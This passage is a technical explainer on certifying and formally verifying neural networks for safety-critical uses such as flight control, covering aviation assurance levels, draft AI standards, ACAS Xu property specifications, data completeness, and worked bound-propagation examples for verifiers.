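# Open research questions in verifying and assuring neural networks for safety-critical industry

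## What must be shown before a neural network does a safety-critical job?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Standard examples are flight controls, railway signalling, emergency shutdown in chemical plants, power-grid control and radiotherapy machines, all of which software has run for decades. Before such software enters service, its maker has to provide assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its use. Good results in trials are not sufficient on their own.

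Engineers now want to build neural networks into the same kinds of product. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, and it can do tasks that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as picking out a runway or a pedestrian in a camera image. But much of the evidence that assurance normally relies on either does not exist for a network or means little. Researchers in machine learning, formal verification and safety engineering are looking for evidence to replace it.

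The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as the combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and safety as a risk below the level that society tolerates. That level depends on the use, so the same aeroplane has different tolerable risks in airline and military service. With conventional methods, the fatality risk on commercial jets had fallen to 0.11 per million flights in 2022, so a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Any new kind of evidence has to compare well with that record.

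### How conventional software gets approved

An airliner's elevator is the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. Before anyone writes the software that moves it, engineers list what could go wrong and what would follow. An elevator that swings to its limit near the ground, without any command from the pilots, would probably destroy the aircraft, and regulators class that outcome as "catastrophic". They accept a catastrophic failure only if it occurs, on average, less than once in 10⁹ flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would average more than 330 years between such failures.

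The class of the failure determines an integrity level, a grade that sets how strong the evidence must be. In aviation, this grade is called the development assurance level (DAL). The scale for large aeroplanes is shown below.

| Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | DAL | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | below 10⁻⁹ | A | every condition in every decision, each shown to matter on its own |
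| Hazardous | below 10⁻⁷ | B | every decision, both ways |
| Major | below 10⁻⁵ | C | every statement |
| Minor | below 10⁻³ | D | no requirement |

The targets apply to the failure of an aircraft function as a whole. Engineers can calculate the hardware's contribution from the rate at which parts break. Software does not wear out, and aviation engineers assign it a level instead of a failure rate. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a level A program must meet 71 objectives and a level D program 26. This approach relies on the assumption that such a demanding process leaves few dangerous mistakes. That assumption is unproven, though experience has so far supported it.

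Many of those objectives concern the chain from a system requirement (say, "in flight above 250 knots, elevator travel shall not exceed 10 degrees") to software requirements, then to a detailed design, and finally to lines of source code. Reviewers follow the chain down to find requirements that nobody implemented, and back up to find code that doesn't trace to any requirement.

Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that those tests exercise. For a decision such as "if the aircraft is airborne and its speed exceeds 250 knots, limit the travel", level B requires one test that makes the whole condition true and one that makes it false. At level A, the testers must also show that each half of the condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: airborne and fast, airborne and slow, and on the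 ground and fast. Testers measure coverage because unexercised code means that either a test is missing or the code does something no requirement calls for.

Other industries take much the same approach under different labels. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and committees have adapted it for sectors including cars (ISO 26262) and railways (IEC 62425). For a system in continuous use, SIL 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, and SIL 4 between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. A system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail on fewer than one in ten demands at SIL 1 and fewer than one in 10,000 at SIL 4. In many industries, the maker then combines the hazards, requirements, tests and analyses in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated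 environment.

### What a neural network is and how it learns

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes several input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one more constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple operation. The most common operation is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

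output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A small network that suggests a cruising altitude from five measurements, such as the aircraft's weight and the air temperature, might have two layers of 20 neurons between the inputs and the single output. It would contain 561 weights and biases. Networks that interpret camera images often have millions.

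Nobody chooses those numbers by hand. In supervised learning, the kind that matters most for safety-critical products at present, developers collect N examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ, the label. A cost function measures how far the network's answers lie from the labels, for instance the average squared error

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where θ stands for all the weights and biases and f_θ(x) for the network's answer to x. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change in θ reduces L fastest. The training program takes a small step that way, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), with η as the step size, and repeats this many thousands of times.

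Developers set aside a second set of examples (the validation set) to compare candidate networks, and a third (the test set) to estimate how well the chosen network will perform on inputs not used in training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, the *Concept Paper*, relies on three separate and independent sets, though in its second issue (March 2024) the agency is willing to consider some overlap for low-criticality uses.

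The test result predicts performance in service only if the inputs in service resemble the examples. Statisticians express this as an assumption that both come from the same probability distribution, called the training distribution. The network also learns any regularity that reduces its training error, including accidental ones. If the tarmac was dry in every training picture of a runway, the network may fail on a wet one, and a test set from the same collection would not reveal the problem.

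Developers of safety-critical products normally freeze a neural network's parameters after training. A frozen network is ordinary arithmetic, so the same input gives the same output on the same computer. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, call the outputs "neither random nor unpredictable". The European aviation standards group EUROCAE, on its web page *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, but the engineers' description fits frozen networks better. The real difficulty is that no person wrote the rule the network applies.

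### Where the usual argument breaks

Much of the conventional process still applies. Engineers can list the hazards, assign an integrity level, write requirements for the system and analyse the hardware. The program that carries out the network's multiplications is conventional code, and DO-178C fits it well enough. The process fails between the system requirements and that code.

A requirement such as "detect the runway" is hard even to state precisely, and the network that must meet it may have 561 weights or 50 million. Nobody can tell which requirement a given weight serves, or which weights fulfil a given requirement. Reviewers therefore can't trace between the two to find requirements that nobody implemented or behaviour that nobody requested. Losing the second check is probably worse, because training on accidental regularities produces unrequested behaviour.

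Structural coverage fails less noticeably, because testers can still measure it and the figure looks excellent. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can give 100% coverage. The code of a simple network is a few nested loops that multiply and add, and every input passes through the same statements. The only recurring decision is whether a neuron's sum is positive, and among 40 neurons a single input will usually produce both outcomes. The network's response to an input depends on its weights, which code coverage does not measure. Testers could instead count combinations of active and inactive neurons, but 40 neurons have up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, and no requirement specifies what the network should do for any of them.

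The remaining evidence is the network's performance on test examples. An error rate estimated from some hundreds of thousands of images cannot by itself come close to establishing the rates in the upper rows of the table. The estimate also holds only for inputs like those in the test set, while much of the worry is about unusual inputs. In addition, developers train the network on powerful machines and then convert it for a small on-board computer. The conversion can change its outputs slightly, so laboratory results may not hold exactly for the product.

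### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned and systematic actions a developer takes to show, with adequate confidence, that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected. The network must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with disturbances, and generalise, meaning that it performs adequately on new data.

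EASA also sets out the order of work. Engineers draw the conventional development process as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through successive levels of testing. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. The developer first derives the network's requirements from those of the system and defines its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which it is meant to work. For a camera, these include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The developer then collects and labels data, and checks them against written quality requirements. After training the model, the developer verifies it, converts it for the on-board computer and verifies the converted version. The work then rejoins the conventional process for tests of the whole system.

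The W sets out which evidence to produce, but it may not be possible to produce all of it. One objective, LM-04, requires quantifiable generalisation bounds, meaning a number for how much worse the network may do on unseen data than on the data at hand. EASA concedes that current technology "may not be at a level commensurate" with some of its objectives. In Issue 02, it initially ruled out levels A and B because developers did not yet have accepted ways to meet the hardest objectives at those levels.

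According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the international standard now in preparation puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to write requirements for measurable characteristics of the network, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and the completeness of its data, and then show that the deployed system meets them. The concern has some merit, because long experience supports the belief that a strict process yields dependable conventional software, but no comparable experience exists for networks. The FAA's approach still faces the same unsolved problems, since an applicant who must state the expected error in service needs a sound method for bounding it.

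The FAA has agreed on a method of compliance for at least one network. Collins Aerospace proposed a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots, using a compact network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. The company described the network's design, ODD, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules. A pilot makes the final decision, and the function is assigned level D, at which DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor a trace from source code to requirements. The case therefore shows that a learned function can pass through the ordinary approval process, but not that a network can meet these two requirements, which are difficult to apply to networks.

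### Where the standards stand in December 2026

Aviation's standard is still in draft, though the drafts are detailed. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, set up a joint committee in 2019 that is now writing the document, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide deck from August of that year, reports about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

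The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled data before deployment and stay fixed afterwards, and only up to level C. The committee, in which regulators take part, had reached no agreement on levels A and B when Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote. A network that controls the elevator therefore has no agreed route to approval. Companion reports on worked use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, are planned for mid-2027.

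EASA is writing rules in parallel, partly because the European Union's AI Act requires it to. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, with general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also sought comments from June to 12 August on Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, rule-based ("symbolic") AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

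In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS is a provisional specification that is quicker to issue than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 joins ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but meet a situation beyond their abilities. Many problems with neural networks are of this last kind, because a network that misreads an unfamiliar scene has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

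The main cross-industry document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a January 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It describes methods but imposes no requirements. TS 22440, a specification meant to go further, has been in draft. Engineers in process plants otherwise rely on IEC 61508, whose 2010 edition lists artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above.

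The US Food and Drug Administration authorises medical devices that contain machine-learning software case by case, and most of those authorised so far are for medical imaging. In December 2024 it issued final guidance under which a manufacturer can agree with the agency in advance how it will later modify a model.

### What two research agendas find missing

Two published agendas set out the research that would give these documents more substance. Chapter 4 of the National Academies report lists ten research gaps. *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), from the German transport safety network SafeTRANS, brings together university researchers and companies including Bosch, Siemens, Volkswagen and ZF. It sorts the open problems into eight groups. SafeTRANS wrote most of the roadmap in 2021, and the National Academies' account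 of verification tools dates from 2023, so both are better guides to what industry needs than to what the latest tools can do.

| What is missing | National Academies (gap number) | SafeTRANS |
|---|---|---|
| Data that define the task | Tools to specify and collect data (1); benchmark data sets that state the harm in each scenario (2) | Databases that contain everything relevant to a function within its ODD |
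| Learning that holds when conditions change | New algorithms and theory (3); ways to prevent or detect reliance on accidental correlations (4) | Physical laws and other prior knowledge built in, with guarantees |
| Reasons for an output | Explanation methods that scale (5) | Explanations that an operator can grasp in the time available |
| Trustworthy uncertainty | Representing (6) and calibrating (7) uncertainty for complex outputs | Guaranteed flagging of inputs unlike the training data |
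| Verification | Larger networks, and approaches beyond scaling (8) | Networks inside control loops; robustness tied to actual safety needs |
| Evidence about the whole system | Evaluation of the application over its life (9); metrics for specific tasks (10) | Safety targets divided among components; safety cases; recertification |

The sources agree most closely on the gap between a network and the system around it. Machine-learning researchers mostly measure a model's accuracy, but safety engineers need to know how its errors affect the aircraft or train. The National Academies describe methods for evaluating whole applications as "largely a green field". According to SafeTRANS, this gap is a problem because engineers normally divide a safety target such as 10⁻⁹ among sensors, computers and actuators, relying on their knowledge of how each kind of part fails. Nobody has a comparable list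 of failure modes for neural networks, so a developer cannot simply assign the network a share of the target and check that it meets it.

The National Academies and SafeTRANS also doubt that the most-studied property of networks, robustness to tiny pixel-level changes in an image, is the most useful one. The National Academies argue that changes in the weather matter more in most applications and that simple perturbations often cannot describe them. SafeTRANS adds that the usual measures treat misclassifications much the same regardless of their consequences for safety. It also finds almost no research on guaranteeing several properties at once (robustness, reliable uncertainty estimates, detection of strange inputs), although a safety-critical product may need all of them.

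The two lists are less useful for judging when a gap is closed. Gap 8, for example, calls for progress in scaling verification but doesn't specify a network size or kind of property that would be enough for any particular use.

The SafeTRANS roadmap suggests avoiding part of the problem by restricting the environment in which a system operates. Line 1 of the Paris Metro runs without drivers, and the construction of its track and stations keeps people and other trains out of the way, so the system has far fewer situations to handle. Such barriers are expensive and cannot be built around a car in city traffic. The roadmap reports that engineers often do not know how to validate a system at all for environments this varied.

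Both agendas list the data first, because the examples take the place of the written requirements used elsewhere. In a deliberately artificial example from SafeTRANS, a method of diagnosis is valid only for Caucasian patients, but the database records nothing about the type of patient. A network could be trained correctly on that database and still misdiagnose other patients, and nothing in the data would reveal that the method is valid only for Caucasian patients.

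## Can the intended behaviour be written down?

A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check a system against. Engineers write one before they program conventional software. For a neural network, they always have examples, and how much else they can write down depends on the task.

Some networks imitate something that already exists, such as a table of correct answers or a physical law. A train's braking distance follows from its speed and deceleration, so a developer who trains a network f to estimate it can require f to stay within a tolerance ε of the formula g:

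|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in the ODD

This is a complete specification, provided somebody can justify the choice of ε.

Other functions have no reference, but engineers know some properties that any acceptable answer must have. Suppose a network in an insulin pump recommends a dose. The dose should never fall when the measured glucose rises and everything else stays the same (monotonicity), and it should never exceed a stated maximum (a bound). Both properties are easy to check, but a network that always recommends no insulin also satisfies them.

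Intended behaviour is hardest to write down for perception. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and nobody can write a formula that separates images with a pedestrian from the rest, which is why a neural network is used.

### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

The most studied example has both a reference and a list of properties. ACAS Xu is a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for a great many encounters and stored the results in a lookup table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe a prototype in which 45 small networks, less than 3 MB in all, replace a table of more than 2 GB. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). It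 has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds, in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (keep going), weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

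Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of these networks. The third one, written out, is:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores

The network must not advise "clear of conflict" when a fast intruder is close, almost straight ahead and coming head-on. Most properties in the field have this form: for every input x in a region P, the output f(x) is in a region Q. A verifier looks for an x in P whose output is outside Q.

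Property 3 checks that the network detects danger when it is too late for detection to help, so it has less to do with avoiding collisions than it seems. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so if they are at the same altitude they meet in less than a second. A strong turn in that time moves an aircraft about 20 feet sideways, while a horizontal separation below 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision.

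The ten properties also leave most inputs unconstrained. Six of them apply to one network each, and one of those six (no strong turns when the vertical separation is large) covers that network's entire input range. But for 40 of the 45 networks, at most the first four properties apply, and together they constrain about 0.02% of the input range by volume. Volume is a crude measure, since most encounters are harmless, but one of these networks could give terrible advice in the remaining 99.98% and still satisfy every property that applies to it.

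More basically, the ten properties ignore time. Each concerns a single output for a single input, whereas a collision results from a sequence of advisories and the aircraft's response to them. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks and aircraft as one system. They worked backwards, second by second, from all the states that count as near collisions to see whether an encounter that began outside the system's operating range could lead there. They made assumptions that favoured the system, namely perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, but still found collisions with the original networks. "Avoid collisions" is therefore a requirement on the networks and the flight dynamics together, and none of the ten properties expresses it.

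### When the properties are wrong

Writing properties is itself error-prone. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested. The violations were then judged acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. That may well have been the right decision, but it means that the requirement was waived to accommodate the network. The counterexample to property 8 exposed an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and in that case the plan was to retrain the network instead.

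A reference can settle such disputes only if people trust it more than the properties. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked the ten properties on the tables themselves and found that four of them (1, 2, 5 and 7) failed for at least one previous advisory. The result is weaker than it sounds, because properties 5 and 7 fail only for previous advisories to which Katz and colleagues never applied them. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which Boniol and colleagues' encoding discards, so it isn't clear exactly what they tested. Still, they are right to ask whether the tables or the operational expectations expressed by the properties define correct behaviour for ACAS Xu.

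A complete reference makes it possible to measure how often a network gives the intended advice, which checking the ten properties cannot do. In the same work, Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables, each of which covers nearly 90 million encounter states. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it was to turn. The networks are early prototypes, and their developers may have trained them on other versions of the tables, so the figures don't describe a finished product.

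Boniol and colleagues also question the need for a network here. They stored each table's advice exactly, as a diagram of yes/no questions with shared branches, which reduced the storage from 944 MB to less than 3 MB. The diagrams omit the scores, so they can handle only one intruder at a time, but in that case the developer does not have to justify an approximation.

When engineers have neither a reference nor a full list of properties, they can look for candidate properties in the trained network. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method that extracts rules of the form "inputs in this region get this advisory". The researchers applied it to one ACAS Xu network using 384,221 labelled inputs, and domain experts validated new properties that it found. But extracted rules describe what the network already does, so each becomes a requirement only after an expert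 has judged it on grounds other than the network's behaviour.

### A language for properties

Verification tools need machine-readable properties, and most use a language called VNN-LIB. Its first version was enough for the ACAS Xu properties, which the annual verification competition has turned into 186 problems. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the competition tests four properties on all 45 networks and six on one network each. The first four are therefore tested on a few networks that Katz and colleagues had deliberately left out, so even these widely used benchmarks have drifted from what their designers specified.

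Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allowed only one network, with one input array and one output array. It had no official grammar, and different tools accepted slightly different dialects. It was also verbose. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of robustness around a single image, which takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

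Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out a replacement with a formal grammar and an exact mathematical meaning for every query. Its most useful addition is that a query can refer to several networks, or to several copies of one. Monotonicity needs this, because it compares two runs. For the insulin pump, the query would be:

is there a pair of inputs x and x′ such that x′ has the higher glucose reading, all other readings are equal, and f(x′) < f(x)?

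If the verifier proves that no such pair exists, the dose never falls as glucose rises. Under version 1.0, users had to merge the two copies into one artificial network first, so the file they verified differed from the one they deployed. Version 2.0 also handles networks with several inputs and outputs, conditions on values inside the network, and a declared number format. Declaring the format as "real" allows the tool to ignore rounding errors.

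Adoption of version 2.0 has been quick. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that every benchmark in the main track came with a version 2.0 specification. Tools fell back on version 1.0 when they did not support a construct.

Many requirements still can't be written as queries. Every query is a test of whether an input with certain features exists, so an author cannot write "for every encounter there is some manoeuvre that avoids a collision", which combines "for every" with "there is". An author also cannot state a probability, such as a miss rate below one in 100,000. A query could chain several copies of a network to represent successive seconds of flight, but it can use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, and the path of a turning aircraft involves sines and cosines. Support for properties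 of a network's derivatives, which would limit how fast its output changes, has only been proposed.

Extending the grammar will not supply a definition of a pedestrian. Requirements for a perception system concern objects in the world, but properties concern arrays of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the "embedding gap". The usual workaround is to require the right answer for every input within a small distance of each image in a data set. This specification covers only pedestrians who look almost exactly like ones already photographed, and it relies on the data set to define the task.

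### Data as the specification

The National Academies say that machine-learning components "are specified by their training data". Taken literally, this means the training set is a list of N requirements, each of the form "for the input xᵢ, answer yᵢ". The list doesn't specify an answer for any other input, so the learning algorithm determines it. A wrong label is then a wrong requirement. If the training set contains no examples of wet runways, the specification doesn't cover them, and no reviewer will find that gap by reading the system requirements.

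It follows that the data need requirements of their own. EASA's process already calls for a defined ODD and written quality requirements for the data, and a further objective (DM-08) makes developers confirm that both the ODD and the data sets are appropriate. At an event that EASA (2024) held, the researchers it had commissioned defined the two central qualities as follows:

- *Completeness*: the data set sufficiently covers the entire space of the ODD for the intended application.
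- *Representativeness*: the distribution of the data set's key characteristics is similar to that of the inputs the application will actually receive.

Completeness and representativeness are conflicting goals for a dataset. Suppose one landing in 10,000 is at night in fog. A representative set of 100,000 landing images contains about ten such scenes, far too few to learn from or test on. A developer who adds a thousand more makes the set more complete but less representative. One answer is to train on the fuller set and estimate performance on the representative one. That requires knowing how often each condition will occur in service, which a developer can only estimate before deployment.

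All of this depends on the ODD being a usable description of data. In the car industry, engineers tend to describe it through scenarios, such as a child running out between parked cars. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) propose a data-centric form for aeronautical products, in which developers explicitly record the parameters that define the ODD, along set dimensions. For a camera that looks for runways, the parameters might be the height of the sun, the distance to the runway and the blur in the image, each with a permitted range. Developers can compare a data set directly with these ranges, which is hard to do with a scenario. However, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) points out that EASA states certain properties an ODD must have but gives developers no format or method for writing one.

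### Why completeness is hard to measure

Even a well-written ODD soon becomes too large to cover. Ten conditions, such as light, rain, blur and runway surface, each divided into only five levels, give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A hundred images of each would make nearly a billion, and a person labelling one image per second without stopping would need 31 years. An eleventh condition would multiply these figures by five.

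A developer can exclude impossible combinations, such as snow at 35 °C. Covering every *pair* of levels instead of every full combination reduces the number much further. Ten conditions have 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of levels, which makes 1,125 in total, and a single image covers 45 of them. Covering all triples raises the total to 15,000. This is manageable, but it assumes that networks rarely fail because of four or more conditions acting together, which nobody has established for perception networks in general. Two images in the same cell can also differ in many ways that the ten conditions do not capture.

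EASA commissioned the largest practical test of methods for measuring these qualities. The French testing laboratory LNE, Airbus Protect and Numalis carried out the project, called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), from May 2022 to May 2024. *MLEAP Final Report*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness and draws on more than 80 references. The team selected about 20 methods, tried them on simple public data sets and then applied the promising ones to aviation tasks, including ACAS Xu and the detection of dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. Some of the results appear below. In "augmented" data, developers have added altered copies of existing examples.

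| Method | Idea | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Plot the data along the directions in which they vary most and look for an even spread | Augmented damage images filled the plot more densely but covered a smaller area |
| Search for uncovered combinations | List the conditions that too few examples share | Directly useful for completeness, but best suited to a few conditions with distinct levels; depends on what counts as "too few" |
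| Entropy | Compare the amount of information in the images of each class | Coarse; a difference may only mean that one class is harder |
| Speech embeddings | Measure how alike recordings are, using numerical summaries of them | None of the four kinds tested captured meaning |
| Cleanlab, a program that flags suspect data | Use a trained model to find likely label errors, outliers and near-duplicates | Helpful for classification; needs a mature model, and people must still examine the results |
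| Neuron coverage | Observe which neurons the data activate | Augmented damage images showed the same trends as the originals |

The most serious problem in the damage data, found simply by counting images, was how few showed lightning strikes. The set analysed with Cleanlab had 3,659 training images of dents but only 28 of lightning strikes, and just three lightning images for testing. The target for the task was above 95% accuracy, but accuracy on three test images can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

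Labelling errors also limit how accurately a test can measure a network's error rate. In MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, Cleanlab reported 120 labelling errors, or one in 500. If a test set had errors at that rate, a measured error rate much below 0.2% would mean little until people had rechecked the labels. Dents are far harder to label than digits, so their labels may contain more errors.

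Galibert and colleagues conclude that no method they tested isolates even a subset of the factors, and that all of them "remain fuzzy" and need expert analysis. They recommend using the ODD to guide what to collect, then using the trained model's behaviour to decide what to add. This is sensible engineering, but it has a weakness as evidence, because a judgement of completeness that depends on one trained model may not hold for the next.

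### Shortcuts and explanations

Suppose that in a training set, every photograph of a damaged aircraft was taken in a hangar and every photograph of an undamaged one was taken outdoors. The rules "answer *damaged* if there is a dent" and "answer *damaged* if the picture was taken indoors" then give the same answer on every example. A network that learns the indoor rule has learned an accidental regularity, which researchers call a shortcut. It still fully meets the specification set by the training data, so the defect is in the specification, which doesn't distinguish the two rules.

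Developers who anticipate a shortcut can prevent it by photographing damaged aircraft outdoors and undamaged aircraft in hangars. Shortcuts that nobody anticipated are harder to deal with. The National Academies would like a guarantee that everything a network has learned has a causal basis, and they note theoretical progress towards this. But the methods often need data from controlled interventions, in which experimenters change one thing and hold the rest fixed, and such data may be difficult to obtain in safety-critical applications.

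Explanation methods seem to offer a way to look inside a neural network. Some produce a heat map of the image regions on which an output depended, and others identify the training examples that influenced it most. The National Academies describe both as labour-intensive "data debuggers" for finding and repairing accidental correlations. For example, if the heat map for a dent highlights the hangar roof, the network may have learned to associate dents with the background.

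Showing that *no* shortcut was learned is much harder, and these methods probably can't do it. A heat map shows which areas of an image affected the output, but not which features in those areas the network used. A bright patch over a dent could mean that the network recognises the dent's shape, or that it responds to how hangar lamps reflect off metal. The map also simplifies the network's calculation and may misrepresent it. Even if every map is accurate and the inspector never misses a sign, a shortcut could still affect about 1% of outputs (at 95% confidence) after an inspection of 300 randomly chosen maps finds nothing wrong. That is very weak assurance for a function with a target of one failure in 100,000.

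Direct tests give better evidence about any particular shortcut. The developer changes the suspected feature, for example by replacing the hangar with an airfield in the same picture, and checks that the answer stays the same. For simple features, a verifier could prove this for a whole range of changes, using two copies of the network as in the monotonicity query. But each test or proof covers only a shortcut that somebody has named, so developers cannot show that they have excluded every shortcut.

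### What would count as an answer

For functions with a reference, most of the pieces of a specification exist, but there is no worked case in which a developer derives the tolerance ε from the system's safety target. The MLEAP team's slides for EASA list a requirement that any implementation of ACAS Xu "must behave similarly to the reference architecture", which leaves open how similar the behaviour must be. The goal is a proof that every network within a stated tolerance of the reference table, flown with realistic aircraft dynamics and imperfect sensors, keeps the collision risk below the target.

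For perception, answering this question would require an experiment. One team would write a data specification for a real function, such as runway detection, and several others would collect data sets using only that document. An independent party would then plant gaps and shortcuts in some of the sets without revealing where. The specification would work if the completeness measures detected the planted defects, and if each set's score, fixed in advance, predicted how often a network trained on that set failed on field data gathered by another team. If this held for several functions, a regulator could set a minimum completeness score, much as it now requires full structural coverage of code at the highest assurance levels.

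## How does a program prove a property of a neural network?

Even for a tiny network f, testing cannot establish that every input x in a region P gives an output f(x) in a region Q. A network with two inputs between −1 and 1, stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers, has about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ possible input combinations, which would take more than 140 years to test at a billion per second. Formal verification tools therefore analyze whole regions of inputs at once.

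In practice, verification tools search for a counterexample, which is an input x in the input set P whose output f(x) falls outside the allowed set Q. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) calls this the dual problem. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Showing that none exists takes far more work, because the tool has to rule out every point in P.

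The following network is small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the requirement is that y must never exceed 2.5. The true maximum of y is 2, so the property holds. The verifier isn't given this maximum, so to prove the property it has to derive an upper bound on y that is no greater than 2.5.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Only a sound verifier can provide safety evidence. It can still be useful if it is incomplete, because at worst it answers "unknown".

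### Interval bounds

The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of numbers. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. For a neuron with many inputs, each with a lower end lᵢ and an upper end uᵢ, the rule is:

upper bound = Σ (positive wᵢ) uᵢ + Σ (negative wᵢ) lᵢ + b

The bound of 4 is correct but too loose to prove the property. To reach 4, x₂ would have to be 1 in the first sum and −1 in the second. Intervals discard the fact that both sums contain the same x₂.

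This error compounds from layer to layer. In one experiment, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter bounds with intervals at some of the neurons in networks with 256 neurons per layer. The final lower bound changed by up to about 6 in a network with four layers and by up to about 790 in one with six.

### Replacing the ReLU with straight lines

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Suppose the sum s that enters a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes s on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs zero. Either way the ReLU is *stable*, and a straight line describes it exactly. If l is negative and u positive, the ReLU is *unstable*, and its graph has a bend at zero. The line that joins the ends of the graph then lies on or above it everywhere:

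ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

Any line λs with a slope λ between 0 and 1 lies on or below the graph.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both ReLUs, so the upper line is s/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives:

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This time x₂ cancels out, because the lines preserve the dependence on x₂ that intervals discard. But the bound of 3 is still above 2.5, because each line overestimates its ReLU, by as much as 1 at s = 0.

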